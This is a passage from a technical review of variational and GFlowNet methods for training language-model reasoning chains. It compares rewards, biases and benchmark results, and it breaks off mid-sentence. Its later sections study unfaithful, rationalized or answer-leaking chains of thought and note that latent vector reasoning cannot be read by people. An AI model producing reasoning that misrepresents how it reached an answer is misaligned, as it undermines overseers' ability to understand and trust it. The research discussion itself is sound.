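Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that used an automatic answer checker on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with short answers. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When JEPO averaged likelihoods over four chains, it did worse than reinforcement learning on the training questions but about as well on the test questions. The version that took the logarithm of each chain's likelihood separately did worse, as expected from the bound. On proofs, models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to the reference proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but that does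 not show whether the proofs they wrote themselves were valid.

JEPO's reward also depends on how the reference answer is worded. A chain that leads to "3.1415926" gets little reward if the reference is "pi". Tang and colleagues therefore concede that reinforcement learning works better when a good checker exists.

### Samplers that see the answer

Zhou and colleagues' two-network method trains the kind of guide that Phan and colleagues had abandoned. When the question-only network learns from the guide's chains, each chain's weight should in principle include the ratio of its probabilities under the two networks. That ratio varies enormously for chains thousands of tokens long, so Zhou and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the per-token ratios.

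They acknowledge that this introduces some bias, and for long chains the effect is large. If the question-only network is $e^{-100}$ times as likely as the guide to write a particular 1,000-token chain, the substitute is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The correction almost disappears, so the weight depends mostly on how often the chain leads to a correct answer. This protects long chains from the shrinking that Phan and colleagues saw, but also lets through chains that the question-only network would hardly ever write.

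Zhou and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards both implicitly favor easier questions. Phan and colleagues made essentially the same criticism of STaR in 2023, though Zhou and colleagues describe the bias as previously unnoticed.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, identify another problem with training on hinted chains. As described earlier, the KL term in the bound hardly penalizes the hinted sampler for leaving out chains that the question-only model often writes. Training may never include those chains, yet the model will write them when it is given a new question without a hint.

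Their method, CoVRL, therefore uses both kinds of proposal. For each training example, it chooses at random between a prompt that asks for reasoning and then an answer, and a prompt that puts the correct answer before the reasoning. One network handles both. The training target gives each next token the average of its probabilities under the two prompts:

$$p'(z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(z_t \mid X, z_{<t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q(z_t \mid X, Y, z_{<t}).$$

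Per-token weights correct for sampling the chain from only one of the prompts. As in LaTRO and JEPO, the reward is the log-probability of the reference answer.

Wen and colleagues report an improvement of 12.4% over the base model and 2.3% over the best competing method that needed no verifier. The second figure is a better measure of what mixing the prompts achieves, and it is small. The mixture would also differ from the posterior even if the hinted half matched it perfectly.

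### Sampling at answer time

All of these methods train a model before test time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) instead uses an unamortized approach, sampling from the model at test time without further training.

MCMC can target the posterior directly when the ending is known, as when filling in a missing sentence in a story. The answer to a new exam question is unknown, so the posterior is just the prior, and a sampler meant to improve on ordinary sampling must target some other distribution.

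One option is to imitate the effect of knowing the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, start from the same application of Bayes' rule that gave the correct probability of a chain's first token:

$$\log \frac{p(z_t \mid X, z_{<t}, Y)}{p(z_t \mid X, z_{<t})} = \log \frac{p(Y \mid X, z_{\le t})}{p(Y \mid X, z_{<t})}.$$

CoT-Flow compares a token's probability with and without the answer in the prompt to measure how much the token raises the answer's probability. During training, when the answer is available, it can use this measure to reward each token separately without a verifier. At inference, it uses a prompt worded as if it included the answer, but with the answer left blank. Among the reasonably probable tokens, it picks the one whose probability this prompt raises most.

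Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 40.8% to 56.7%, and its outputs were more than 15% shorter on average across benchmarks. The gains were less consistent for larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version improved on all four mathematics benchmarks but got slightly worse on all three general ones.

Liu and colleagues justify the blank by reporting that the log-ratio changes little whichever answer the prompt contains. But this is evidence against interpreting the log-ratio as information about the answer. If a random answer gives much the same values as the correct one, the values more likely reflect how a model writes when asked to explain a known result. That style may well be better, which would explain the gains even if the method doesn't approximate the posterior.

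*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) keeps the variational bound but applies it separately to each question. The method alternates between writing a chain of thought and adjusting a vector that represents the reasoning strategy, to make the two fit each other. It doesn't use the correct answer, so a chain can fit its vector and still be wrong.

The table compares the main methods.

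| Method | Target distribution | Does the sampler see Y? | Training samples | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet (2023) | Posterior under a fixed scoring model, sometimes sharpened | Only when filling gaps | Off-policy | Misses chains that never enter a batch; inherits the scoring model's errors |
| STaR (2022) | Prior restricted to correct chains, reduced to one chain per question | Only when retrying a failure | Off-policy | Drops hard questions; little diversity |
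| TRICE (2023) | Prior restricted to correct chains | At most for the starting chains | Fresh proposals, plus stored chains | Stale chains for hard questions |
| LaTRO (2024) | Original prior times a high power of the likelihood | No | On-policy | Concentrates on the chains with the highest likelihood; the scorer changes during training |
| JEPO (2025) | No fixed posterior; raises a bound on log p(Y\|X) | No | On-policy | Depends on the wording of the reference answer |
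| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | Posterior given any correct wording of the answer | Yes | Off-policy | Per-token weights barely correct long chains |
| CoVRL (2025) | Token-by-token mixture of hinted and unhinted sampling | For some examples | Off-policy, with weights | The mixture differs from the posterior |
| CoT-Flow decoding (2026) | None; picks one token at a time | No, a blank replaces it | No training | May reflect the prompt's style more than the answer |

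## Later GFlowNet training: verifier rewards and continuous thoughts

In Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the scoring model gave some invalid chains thousands of times the reward of valid ones. Most later GFlowNet methods for reasoning replace the answer's likelihood with a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is right. A few also replace the words of the chain with vectors, lists of numbers that the network feeds back to itself. Either change can alter what the GFlowNet samples, because a distribution proportional to a reward is a posterior only if the reward has the right form.

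### When a reward defines a posterior

For the reward to define a posterior, it must be the product of a prior and a likelihood. The prior must be a probability distribution over chains that doesn't depend on the answer, and the likelihood must be proportional to the probability of some evidence given the chain. Anyone can rescale a bounded score to lie between 0 and 1 and call it the probability of some event, so the requirement on the likelihood means little unless that event is worth conditioning on.

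The most common reward in later work is

$$R(Z) = p_0(Z \mid X)\, e^{\beta r(Z)},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, often called the reference model, and $r$ is 1 if the chain's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This reward passes the test. Dividing it by the constant $e^{\beta}$ leaves a likelihood of 1 for correct chains and $e^{-\beta}$ for wrong ones. The evidence is then the approval of a slightly leaky verifier, which passes every correct chain and lets a wrong one through with probability $e^{-\beta}$.

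Suppose that in the apple problem, "There are 23 apples and 6 more." always leads to a wrong answer and the other three chains always lead to 9. With $\beta = 8$, the wrong chain makes up 0.03% of samples and the others about 60%, 30% and 10%. These percentages nearly equal the posterior probabilities under Phan and colleagues' all-or-nothing likelihood.

Using the verifier's score alone removes the prior, so the three correct chains get a third each and "The answer is 9." rises from 10% to 33%. The result is much worse if we allow all possible texts. When a verifier checks only the final answer, nearly every string that passes consists of random tokens followed by the right answer. Without the prior to favor text that looks like reasoning, an exact sampler would almost always write one of those strings.

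Likelihoods have been unreliable outside arithmetic too. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GFlowNet to search for good prompts. Their latent variable is one instruction that applies to every question in a task, so it is more like a shared parameter than a chain is. They started from a true posterior, the likelihood of a small training set times the prompt's probability under a reference model. But they found this likelihood was only weakly correlated with test accuracy for most tasks, so they replaced it with the number of training questions answered correctly.

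A count of correct answers is much weaker evidence than a likelihood. Suppose one prompt gets all ten training questions right and another gets five. The count favors the first prompt by 2 to 1. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each question it gets right and 0.1 on each one it gets wrong, the likelihood favors the first prompt by $9^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. The count still defines a posterior, but the only evidence it uses is that the model answered one randomly chosen training question correctly.

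The prior is a bigger problem. Cho and colleagues keep adding successful prompts to the reference model's instructions, so its probabilities already reflect the training data and the same evidence counts twice. The method still averaged 78.7% on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method.

### Adding where Bayes' rule multiplies

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flow of Reasoning*, trained Llama-3-8B on puzzles, using only 15 examples for some tasks. Their GFlowNet chooses a whole reasoning step at a time instead of a token. In BlocksWorld, where the goal is to rearrange colored blocks, a step is a move such as picking up the blue block. Different orders of moves can produce the same arrangement, so the backward probability $P_B$ is no longer always 1, as it is for text. Yu and colleagues divide it equally among the possible previous arrangements.

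The reward for a BlocksWorld plan is

$$R = 100 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}] + \lambda \sum_t \frac{-1}{\log p_{LM}(a_t \mid s_{t-1})},$$

where $a_t$ is a move, $s_{t-1}$ is the arrangement before it and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for confident moves. This is not a prior times a likelihood, because the model's confidence is added to the success score. The sum also behaves oddly. With $\lambda = 1$, a move with probability 0.5 adds 1.4, but a move with probability 0.99 adds 99.5, almost as much as reaching the goal. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy suffered when $\lambda$ was too large.

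The reward for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, is 100 for success plus the untrained model's probability of writing all the steps. That probability would be a proper prior if it multiplied the success score, but because it is added, it has almost no effect. If two correct solutions have prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, a posterior sampler would write the first solution 200 times as often as the second, but under this reward the ratio is 100.2 to 100.001. For the GSM8K word problems, the basic reward is the success score alone.

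These samplers presumably avoid gibberish because the puzzles allow few moves and training starts from a pretrained model. Dropping the prior means they don't sample the posterior, but it also helps explain why their solutions are diverse and sometimes unusual, since a rare correct solution gets the same reward as a common one.

The table shows results on BlocksWorld problems that need six moves. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 40 attempts. Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per solved problem.

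| Method | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 1.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 24.6 | 1.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then Hu and colleagues' method | 40.7 | 1.05 |
| Flow of Reasoning | 78.4 | 1.33 |
| Flow of Reasoning without the bonus for confident moves | 47.1 | 1.21 |
| Flow of Reasoning without local search | 53.9 | 1.31 |

Local search takes the best plan in each batch, cuts off its end and completes it again with random moves. It adds about 24 points of accuracy, and the bonus adds 31. Without either one, Flow of Reasoning would still beat Hu and colleagues' method, but by a much smaller margin. All the trained methods used the same examples, though Yu and colleagues do not claim that they used equal computation. PPO made the supervised model worse, so it was a weak baseline here.

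A diversity of 1.33 is also modest in absolute terms, because it means 40 attempts produced a second solution for at most a third of the solved problems.

On GSM8K, with four attempts per problem, Flow of Reasoning solved 57.4% and supervised fine-tuning 52.7%. Adding scores from a process reward model, a network that rates each step, raised Flow of Reasoning's result to 62.6%. The GSM8K comparison had no PPO baseline. On a logic benchmark, Flow of Reasoning matched STaR on familiar problems (about 89% each) and beat it on unfamiliar ones, 63.1% to 50.1%. However, Flow of Reasoning's reward checked every step against the known correct path, whereas STaR learned from final answers.

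Yu and colleagues mention one concurrent project, by Takase and colleagues (2024), that applied GFlowNet fine-tuning to mathematics alone.

### Longer chains and larger models

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to responses of up to 8,000 tokens and compared it with PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and scores each relative to the others. FlowRL's reward has the common form of the reference model's probability times an exponentiated verifier score, with $\beta = 15$. The reference-model term comes from earlier GFlowNet work, including *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*.

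In theory, the target is therefore a posterior given a correct answer, but two adjustments to the loss change it. The first rescales each verifier score using the mean and standard deviation of the eight responses in its group. The rescaled scores of a right and a wrong response differ by 2 if four of the eight are correct, but by about 3 if only one is. The strength of the evidence for one chain therefore depends on how many other chains in its group succeeded.

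The second adjustment divides the log-probabilities by the length of the response, because otherwise long responses caused exploding gradients. If we treat the rescaled score $\hat r$ as fixed, the loss is zero when

$$q(Z \mid X) = p_0(Z \mid X)\, e^{|Z|\,(\beta \hat r(Z) - \log C)},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $C$ is the learned total. The length now appears in the exponent. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, and half of its correct responses have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000. A posterior sampler would keep that even split. A sampler with zero loss would write the longer responses 70% of the time. The target is then a posterior tilted toward long responses.

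The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. It includes a successor, *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 22.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | – | – |
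| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | failed to converge | failed to converge |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | – | 78.3 | 83.4 |

FlowRL had the best average in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but not the best result on every benchmark. With the 32-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 26.9% on AIME 2024 and FlowRL scored 24.0%. All methods used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. The baselines may also have been weak, since GRPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, from 27.0% to 19.0%. Liu and colleagues probably copied their 7B scores for PPO and GRPO from Zhu and colleagues instead of repeating the runs, because the scores match to the second decimal.

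GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO shrinks from 8.4 points on the 7B model to 2.5 on the 30B and about 1 on the 235B. The larger models started near the top of several benchmarks, so they had less room to improve. GFlowRL also ran for only 30 steps on the 235B model, while GRPO ran for 100. DeepCoder-14B, a well-tuned GRPO model for programming, is a harder baseline to beat. It has a rating of 1,936 on Codeforces problems, while a GFlowRL model of the same size reached 2,048.

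### A total that random numbers can replace

FlowRL learns the total reward $C$ with a small network. Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers and kept everything else the same. The average accuracy of the 7B model rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. They concluded that the learned total contributes almost nothing to FlowRL's gains.

The source of the training chains helps explain this result. Tiapkin and colleagues noted that when the sampler supplies its own training chains, trajectory balance follows the gradient of a KL divergence. An estimate of $\log C$ that doesn't depend on the chain doesn't affect the average gradient, for the same reason that TRICE's control variate averages zero. A poor estimate therefore makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction, apart from a small effect of the length adjustment. The estimate would affect the average direction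 if the chains came from another source, such as the worked solutions in Hu and colleagues' replay buffer. FlowRL and GFlowRL train on responses from a recent version of the sampler, so they make little use of the GFlowNet loss's ability to learn from any chain, which is its main practical advantage.

When the model trains on its own samples, FlowRL is therefore close to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A fair test of the GFlowNet loss would compare it with GRPO using a KL penalty chosen to give the same target distribution, but neither paper's main comparison does this.

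The learned total did cause instability. In 55 of 421 training steps, the size of FlowRL's gradient exceeded one million. GFlowRL avoids this by estimating $\log C$ from each question's group of responses. It also limits the error that any one response can contribute. Without this limit, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, which removed about three-quarters of GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL.

Liu and colleagues prove that if their loss reaches zero without the length adjustment, the sampler has the target distribution $p_0 e^{\beta r}$. They add that training may not reach zero loss. In an artificial test with three separate clusters, FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform after 500 steps, which is more steps than a language model typically gets in this kind of training.

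### How varied are the solutions?

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the variety of each model's responses to AIME problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with o4-mini, which gave PPO 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The differences are large, but the scores don't measure the number of valid solutions. Zhu and colleagues had the judge evaluate all responses, and FlowRL's accuracy on AIME was at most 24%, so most of those responses were wrong. A model could raise its score by making more varied mistakes. Flow of Reasoning's measure counts only correct solutions, and its gains were much smaller.

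Liu and colleagues also measured diversity only on the 7B model, so there is no direct evidence that GFlowNet training keeps a 235-billion-parameter model's solutions varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* had already criticized FlowRL for settling on a few solutions. The judges rated FlowRL's solutions as more varied than those from PPO or GRPO, which is compatible with that criticism.

### Latent Thought Flow

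A chain of thought written in words takes one pass through the network per token. Latent reasoning methods are meant to save computation by having the network produce vectors as intermediate steps and words only for the answer. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such a system as a GFlowNet in *Latent Thought Flow*.

After reading the question, the network generates a sequence of vectors, which Zou and colleagues call thoughts. Before each one, it stops with the probability it gives to a special end-of-reasoning token. Otherwise, it computes a mean and a spread for each number in the next vector and draws the vector from that Gaussian distribution. After at most 32 thoughts, it writes an answer in words. Training uses the correct answer only to compute the losses, so the sampler never sees it and is of the $q(Z \mid X)$ kind.

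The reward for a chain of $T$ thoughts is

$$R(Z) = \Bigl[\text{Ver} + p(Y \mid XZ)^{1/|Y|}\Bigr]\, e^{-0.03\,T},$$

where Ver is 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the second term is the average probability per token of the correct answer (a geometric average). The last factor is the length penalty. It is mild, since ten extra thoughts reduce the reward by only 26%.

The reward also favors correct answers only mildly. A chain of three thoughts that leads to the correct answer, and gives that answer's tokens an average probability of 0.9, has a reward of $1.9 \times e^{-0.09}$, or about 1.74. A one-thought chain that leads to a wrong answer, but gives the correct answer's tokens an average probability of 0.4, has a reward of about 0.39. If these were the only two chains, a perfect sampler would write the wrong one 18% of the time. Under FlowRL's exponential reward,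 it would almost never do so.

The loss is the subtrajectory balance loss from Hu and colleagues' paper, with probability densities in place of token probabilities. Zou and colleagues add a weight to every stretch of the chain:

$$\omega = \frac{e^{\bar h}}{\text{average of } e^{\bar h} \text{ over the sampled chains}}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average entropy of the Gaussian distributions along the stretch, so training concentrates where the sampler is least certain. The weights don't change the target, because they multiply squared errors and an error of zero stays zero.

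### A posterior without a proper prior

Zou and colleagues call their target a "reward-induced posterior", but the reward contains no prior over thoughts. This omission causes more problems for vectors than for words. To compare the total reward of one-thought chains with the reward for stopping immediately, we have to integrate the reward over the volume of possible vectors, and the size of that volume depends on the units. If we doubled every number in a 1,000-dimensional vector without changing what the network does with it, the volume would grow by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Another thought reduces the reward by only 3%, so in theory the choice of units could affect chain length far more than the length penalty does.

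The integral may also be infinite. If the network gives the correct answer some minimum probability above zero however large the numbers get, the total reward is infinite and no distribution can be proportional to the reward. A prior density over thoughts would solve both problems, because it has the same units as the sampler's density and integrates to 1.

Latent Thought Flow uses what Zou and colleagues call a reference prior. During training, a second branch of the network learns to predict vectors made from written solutions, which keeps the thoughts in a meaningful region. This adds a separate term to the training loss, whose weight falls from 3.0 to 0.1 over 100 epochs. The term isn't part of the reward, so it influences where the sampler searches but not the distribution it should converge to.

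Another loss trains the network to produce the correct answer after its sampled thoughts. Gradients from this loss pass back through the thoughts and push the sampler toward those that make the answer most likely. The complete method therefore both matches a distribution and maximizes a likelihood.

### What Latent Thought Flow gains

Zou and colleagues report 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, on average, than two earlier latent reasoning methods, CoLaR and ReGuLaR. These are relative gains, and the gains over ReGuLaR, the stronger of the two methods, are smaller. This table gives average accuracy as a percentage, first on the three fine-tuning tasks and then on three other mathematics datasets.

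| Original model | ReGuLaR, fine-tuning tasks | Latent Thought Flow, fine-tuning tasks | ReGuLaR, other tasks | Latent Thought Flow, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6 | 59.7 | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.1 | 68.9 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.1 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 50.9 |

The gains appear with every model and are about 3 to 4 points on the fine-tuning tasks and 2 on the others. The chains were already very short. On the fine-tuning tasks, ReGuLaR averaged about 2.1 thoughts per chain and Latent Thought Flow about 1.9. On two of the three tasks the average was around 1.2, so most of these chains were a single vector.

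The comparison with written chains of thought is hard to believe. On GSM8K-Aug, a version of GSM8K with additional training data, Llama-3.1-8B scores 19.2% with written chains and 53.1% with Latent Thought Flow. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 76.8% on GSM8K without any extra training. The written chains in Zou and colleagues' baseline average about 120 tokens for every model and dataset, so a length limit may have cut them off.

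The ablations, all on the 1B model, help show which parts of the method matter:

| Training objective | Accuracy | Thoughts per chain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.5 | 12.3 |
| Comparing only neighboring prefixes | 56.0 | 7.3 |
| Trajectory balance | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| Subtrajectory balance without entropy weights | 58.7 | 1.9 |
| Full method without the reference prior | 59.3 | 2.8 |
| Full method | 59.7 | 1.9 |

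Comparing all pairs of prefixes accounts for most of the shortening, probably because it rewards the sampler separately for every position where it could have stopped. Entropy weighting adds about one point with 20 sampled chains per question and 0.4 points with five. The reference prior has little effect on accuracy but shortens the chains by almost a third.

For the GRPO run, Zou and colleagues replaced the entire training objective, which also removed the answer loss and the reference prior. The runs with the two other GFlowNet losses kept both terms, so the GRPO result can't show that matching a distribution works better than maximizing a reward.

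Sampling ten chains per question instead of one raised accuracy from 59.7% to 62.1%, so the chains must differ in ways that affect the answer. Zou and colleagues' other evidence of diversity is the entropy of the vectors, which was higher than in CoLaR or ReGuLaR. But slightly different vectors can lead to the same reasoning, so high entropy doesn't necessarily mean several ways of solving the problem.

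### Exact likelihoods for continuous thoughts

*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NF-CoT, which instead learns a distribution over thoughts from written chains. It uses a normalizing flow, a reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. Despite the name, normalizing flows are unrelated to GFlowNets.

Training has three stages for each written chain:

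1. An encoder compresses the chain into 64 vectors, $e$.
2. A small reversible network turns them into 64 other vectors, $u$, that are easier to predict from left to right.
3. The language model learns to predict each vector in $u$ from the question and the vectors before it, then to write the answer in words.

The likelihood of the encoded chain is

$$\log p(e \mid X) = \log p(u \mid X) + \log\bigl|\det J\bigr|,$$

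where the last term measures how much the reversible network stretches or squeezes space around $e$. It corrects for the kind of change in units that affects Latent Thought Flow's target. Every chain also has 64 vectors, so the method never has to compare volumes with different numbers of dimensions. To answer a new question, the model samples $u$ directly and needs neither the encoder nor the reversible network.

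The exact likelihood is for one particular sequence of thoughts. Computing the total probability of an answer still requires integrating over all possible thoughts, just as it requires summing over all chains with text. Latent Thought Flow can also compute its sampler's density exactly, since that density is a product of Gaussians and stopping probabilities. Unlike Latent Thought Flow, NF-CoT trains its density to fit real examples of reasoning, so that density can serve as $p_{LM}(Z \mid X)$.

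NF-CoT is therefore a learned prior, and its supervised training doesn't infer thoughts from answers. Multiplying its density by the probability of the answer would give the continuous counterpart of Hu and colleagues' $p_{LM}(XZY)$, which Latent Thought Flow lacks and a GFlowNet could use as its reward. Tu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with GRPO, using software tests as the reward.

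Tu and colleagues evaluated NF-CoT on five Python programming benchmarks. The original model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 55.8% of problems on average at the first attempt, NF-CoT solved 68.8%, and GRPO raised that to 70.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data helped much less. On the four benchmarks where they report both methods, it raised the average from 65.3% to 67.5%, compared with 80.0% for NF-CoT.

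NF-CoT also improved with more attempts, solving 78.3% of HumanEval+ problems with one attempt and 97.5% with 128. LaDiR, a latent reasoning method that uses diffusion, rose from 73.2% to 90.2%. Tu and colleagues found structural differences among the programs that passed. This is more convincing evidence of diversity than the entropy of the vectors because the programs are known to work.

### Chains that nobody can read

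Hu and colleagues printed the chains of thought, which revealed the flaw in their reward. If the same samplers had produced vectors instead of text, we would know only how often their answers were right.

Readable chains also allow help from outside tools, such as a calculator or a process reward model, which can't use a vector unless a network is trained to translate it. Switching to vectors also loses the pretrained model's prior. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence without further training, but not to a vector, so NF-CoT has to learn a prior over thought vectors from 1.4 million coding examples.

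A decoder can recover some text from the sampled vectors, because the reversible network maps every set of them to a set that the decoder can turn into words. For the same programming problem, different samples sometimes decoded into descriptions of different strategies. Tu and colleagues treat these texts only as "qualitative probes" and warn against reading them as faithful explanations of the model's reasoning. The decoder learned to reconstruct written chains, so it will produce text that looks like a written chain even from vectors that no written chain would have produced. GRPO makes such vectors more likely, since it rewards any vectors that lead to a working program.

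## Whether a sampled chain explains the answer

In their ethics statement, Hu and colleagues list the interpretability of language models' reasoning among the areas that could benefit from their method. But a high posterior probability shows only that a chain is predictive: it fits the question and makes the answer likely. It may still not be true, valid or faithful. In the apple problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought), a chain could lack any one of these and still lead a model to answer 9:

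| Property | What it requires | A chain that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| True | The chain's statements are correct | "The cafeteria began with 3 apples and bought 6, so it has 9." |
| Valid | Each step follows from the question or from earlier steps | "The cafeteria began with 23 apples and bought 6, so it has 9." |
| Faithful | The chain describes how the network reached its answer | "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more", if the network had settled on 9 before writing it |

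A reader can check the first two properties from the text, but faithfulness depends on what the network computed, so the same sentence could be faithful from one network but not from another. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore separates two tests. The first compares a model's chain with the correct chain, and a model can pass it with an explanation made up after reaching the answer. The second changes a middle step and checks whether what follows changes accordingly.

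Researchers don't always use the words this way. *FaithRL* (2026) calls a step "faithful" if a language model judges that it agrees with the reference solution, which is closer to validity. Training designed to increase the share of such steps raised it from 51.4% to 82.5% on one dataset, while ordinary GRPO training produced no meaningful increase.

### Chains that state the answer

The easiest way for a chain to make an answer likely is to state it, as "The answer is 9." did in the apple problem. A good chain may also end with the answer, as the valid arithmetic chains did, so a chain leaks the answer only when it states the answer without first deriving it.

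The prior is the main defense. Suppose "The answer is 9." has a prior of 0.002 and a likelihood of about 1. There are also 5,000 different worked solutions, each with a prior of 0.0001, and the remaining chains never lead to 9. How often a posterior sampler leaks then depends on how well the working succeeds:

| | Likelihood of "9" after working | Total for worked chains | Total for the leaking chain | Share of samples that leak |
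|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Hard question | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 80% |

On the easy question, the prior outweighs the effect of the leak because there are so many ways to write out the working. On the hard question, the model is more likely to reach the right answer by a lucky guess than by a derivation, so most chains would be guesses even if they were sampled from the exact posterior.

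A reward maximizer would leak in both cases. Even on the easy question, the leaking chain has about 22 times the reward of any single worked chain, and the number of worked chains doesn't affect a maximizer. Matching the distribution therefore has a real advantage, but sharpening the reward reduces it. On the easy question, squaring the reward raises the leaking share to 9%, and cubing it raises it to 69%.

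Phan and colleagues' right-or-wrong likelihood provides no further protection, because it can't distinguish a derivation from a bare statement.

Hu and colleagues limited what the sampler could write, which gives some protection against chains that leak the answer. In arithmetic, the sampler could use only numbers and operators, so it could not write "The answer is 24", but it could still write 24 with some padding. In the review task, the five-token limit still allowed "This review is subjective, so it is subjective." None of the most common chains contained the label, although "based on facts" comes close to paraphrasing it. A short limit can also make leakage more likely, because an answer usually takes fewer words than a reason.

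The last safeguard is to hide the answer from the sampler, as Hu and colleagues did in both reasoning tasks. A network that reads only the question can leak the answer only if it can guess it or has memorized it. The squared loss also discourages guessing when the network can't predict which answer is right. Suppose two answers are equally likely and three chains have equal priors. Two of the chains each name a different answer, giving the named answer a likelihood of 0.9 and the other 0.001. The third chain names neither and gives both a likelihood of 0.5.

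Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation for questions with several answers, the sampler writes the noncommittal chain 89% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning on posterior samples would produce it 36% of the time. This effect would favor chains like "About a movie review", which was common for both labels, though GPT-J may instead have given that phrase a high prior.

### Explaining an answer already given

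In the latent-variable model, the chain comes before the answer, but the network $q(Z \mid X, Y)$ receives the answer as input and then generates the chain. The chain therefore can't be a record of how that network found the answer. It may be a derivation that would have led to the answer, or only a rationalization, an argument shaped to reach a conclusion fixed in advance.

If chains are scored only as right or wrong, a perfectly trained sampler that sees the answer would produce the same distribution as writing chains without the answer and keeping those that reach it. But showing a language model the answer doesn't make it apply Bayes' rule, because the model writes whatever usually follows such a prompt. Zhou and colleagues, for example, put the solution before the thoughts and prompt their hinted network to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps".

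*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on chains written with the answer in the prompt affects a model's accuracy. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write chains for 935 mathematics problems, with or without the answer in its prompt. They kept only correct chains and fine-tuned copies of the same model on each set. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

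| Training chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.2 |
| Written without the answer | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to reach it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Training on answer-blind chains gave 71.7% on the harder AIME problems, while training on hinted chains gave 44.4%. Length doesn't explain the lower score, because answer-blind chains cut to the length of the hinted ones still gave 95.0% on MATH-500.

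The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the hinted chains, compared with 26.6% of the chains written without a hint. A model trained only on the hinted chains with early answers scored 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each of those chains and trained again, accuracy rose to 88.8%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from a line that the trained model could not legitimately produce, since it has no hint on a new problem.

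Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to sampling chains conditioned on the answer. That description is too broad for latent-variable training. The model generated their successful chains without seeing the answer, but the filter then removed every chain that missed it, which is also conditioning on the answer in the Bayesian sense. Apart from the sampling temperature of 0.6, those chains are close to samples from the right-or-wrong posterior. The experiment is therefore evidence against substituting a hinted prompt for the posterior, and evidence for using the posterior itself.

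Training can move a hinted sampler toward the posterior. Zhou and colleagues train their hinted network on chains written by the question-only network, which should weaken the patterns their prompt encourages. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) uses a KL term to keep the hinted sampler away from reasoning that would be unavailable without the answer. It criticizes RAVR, an earlier hinted method, for training the question-only model to imitate reasoning written with knowledge of the answer.

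Telling the model to hide the answer works less well. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that such instructions reduced the overlap in words between chain and answer but increased the answer's influence on the choice of each token. They measured that influence by how much the model's uncertainty about the next token fell when they gave the model the answer.

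Another of their measures bears directly on the GFlowNet reward. For a chain $Z$ and a one-token answer $Y$, it is

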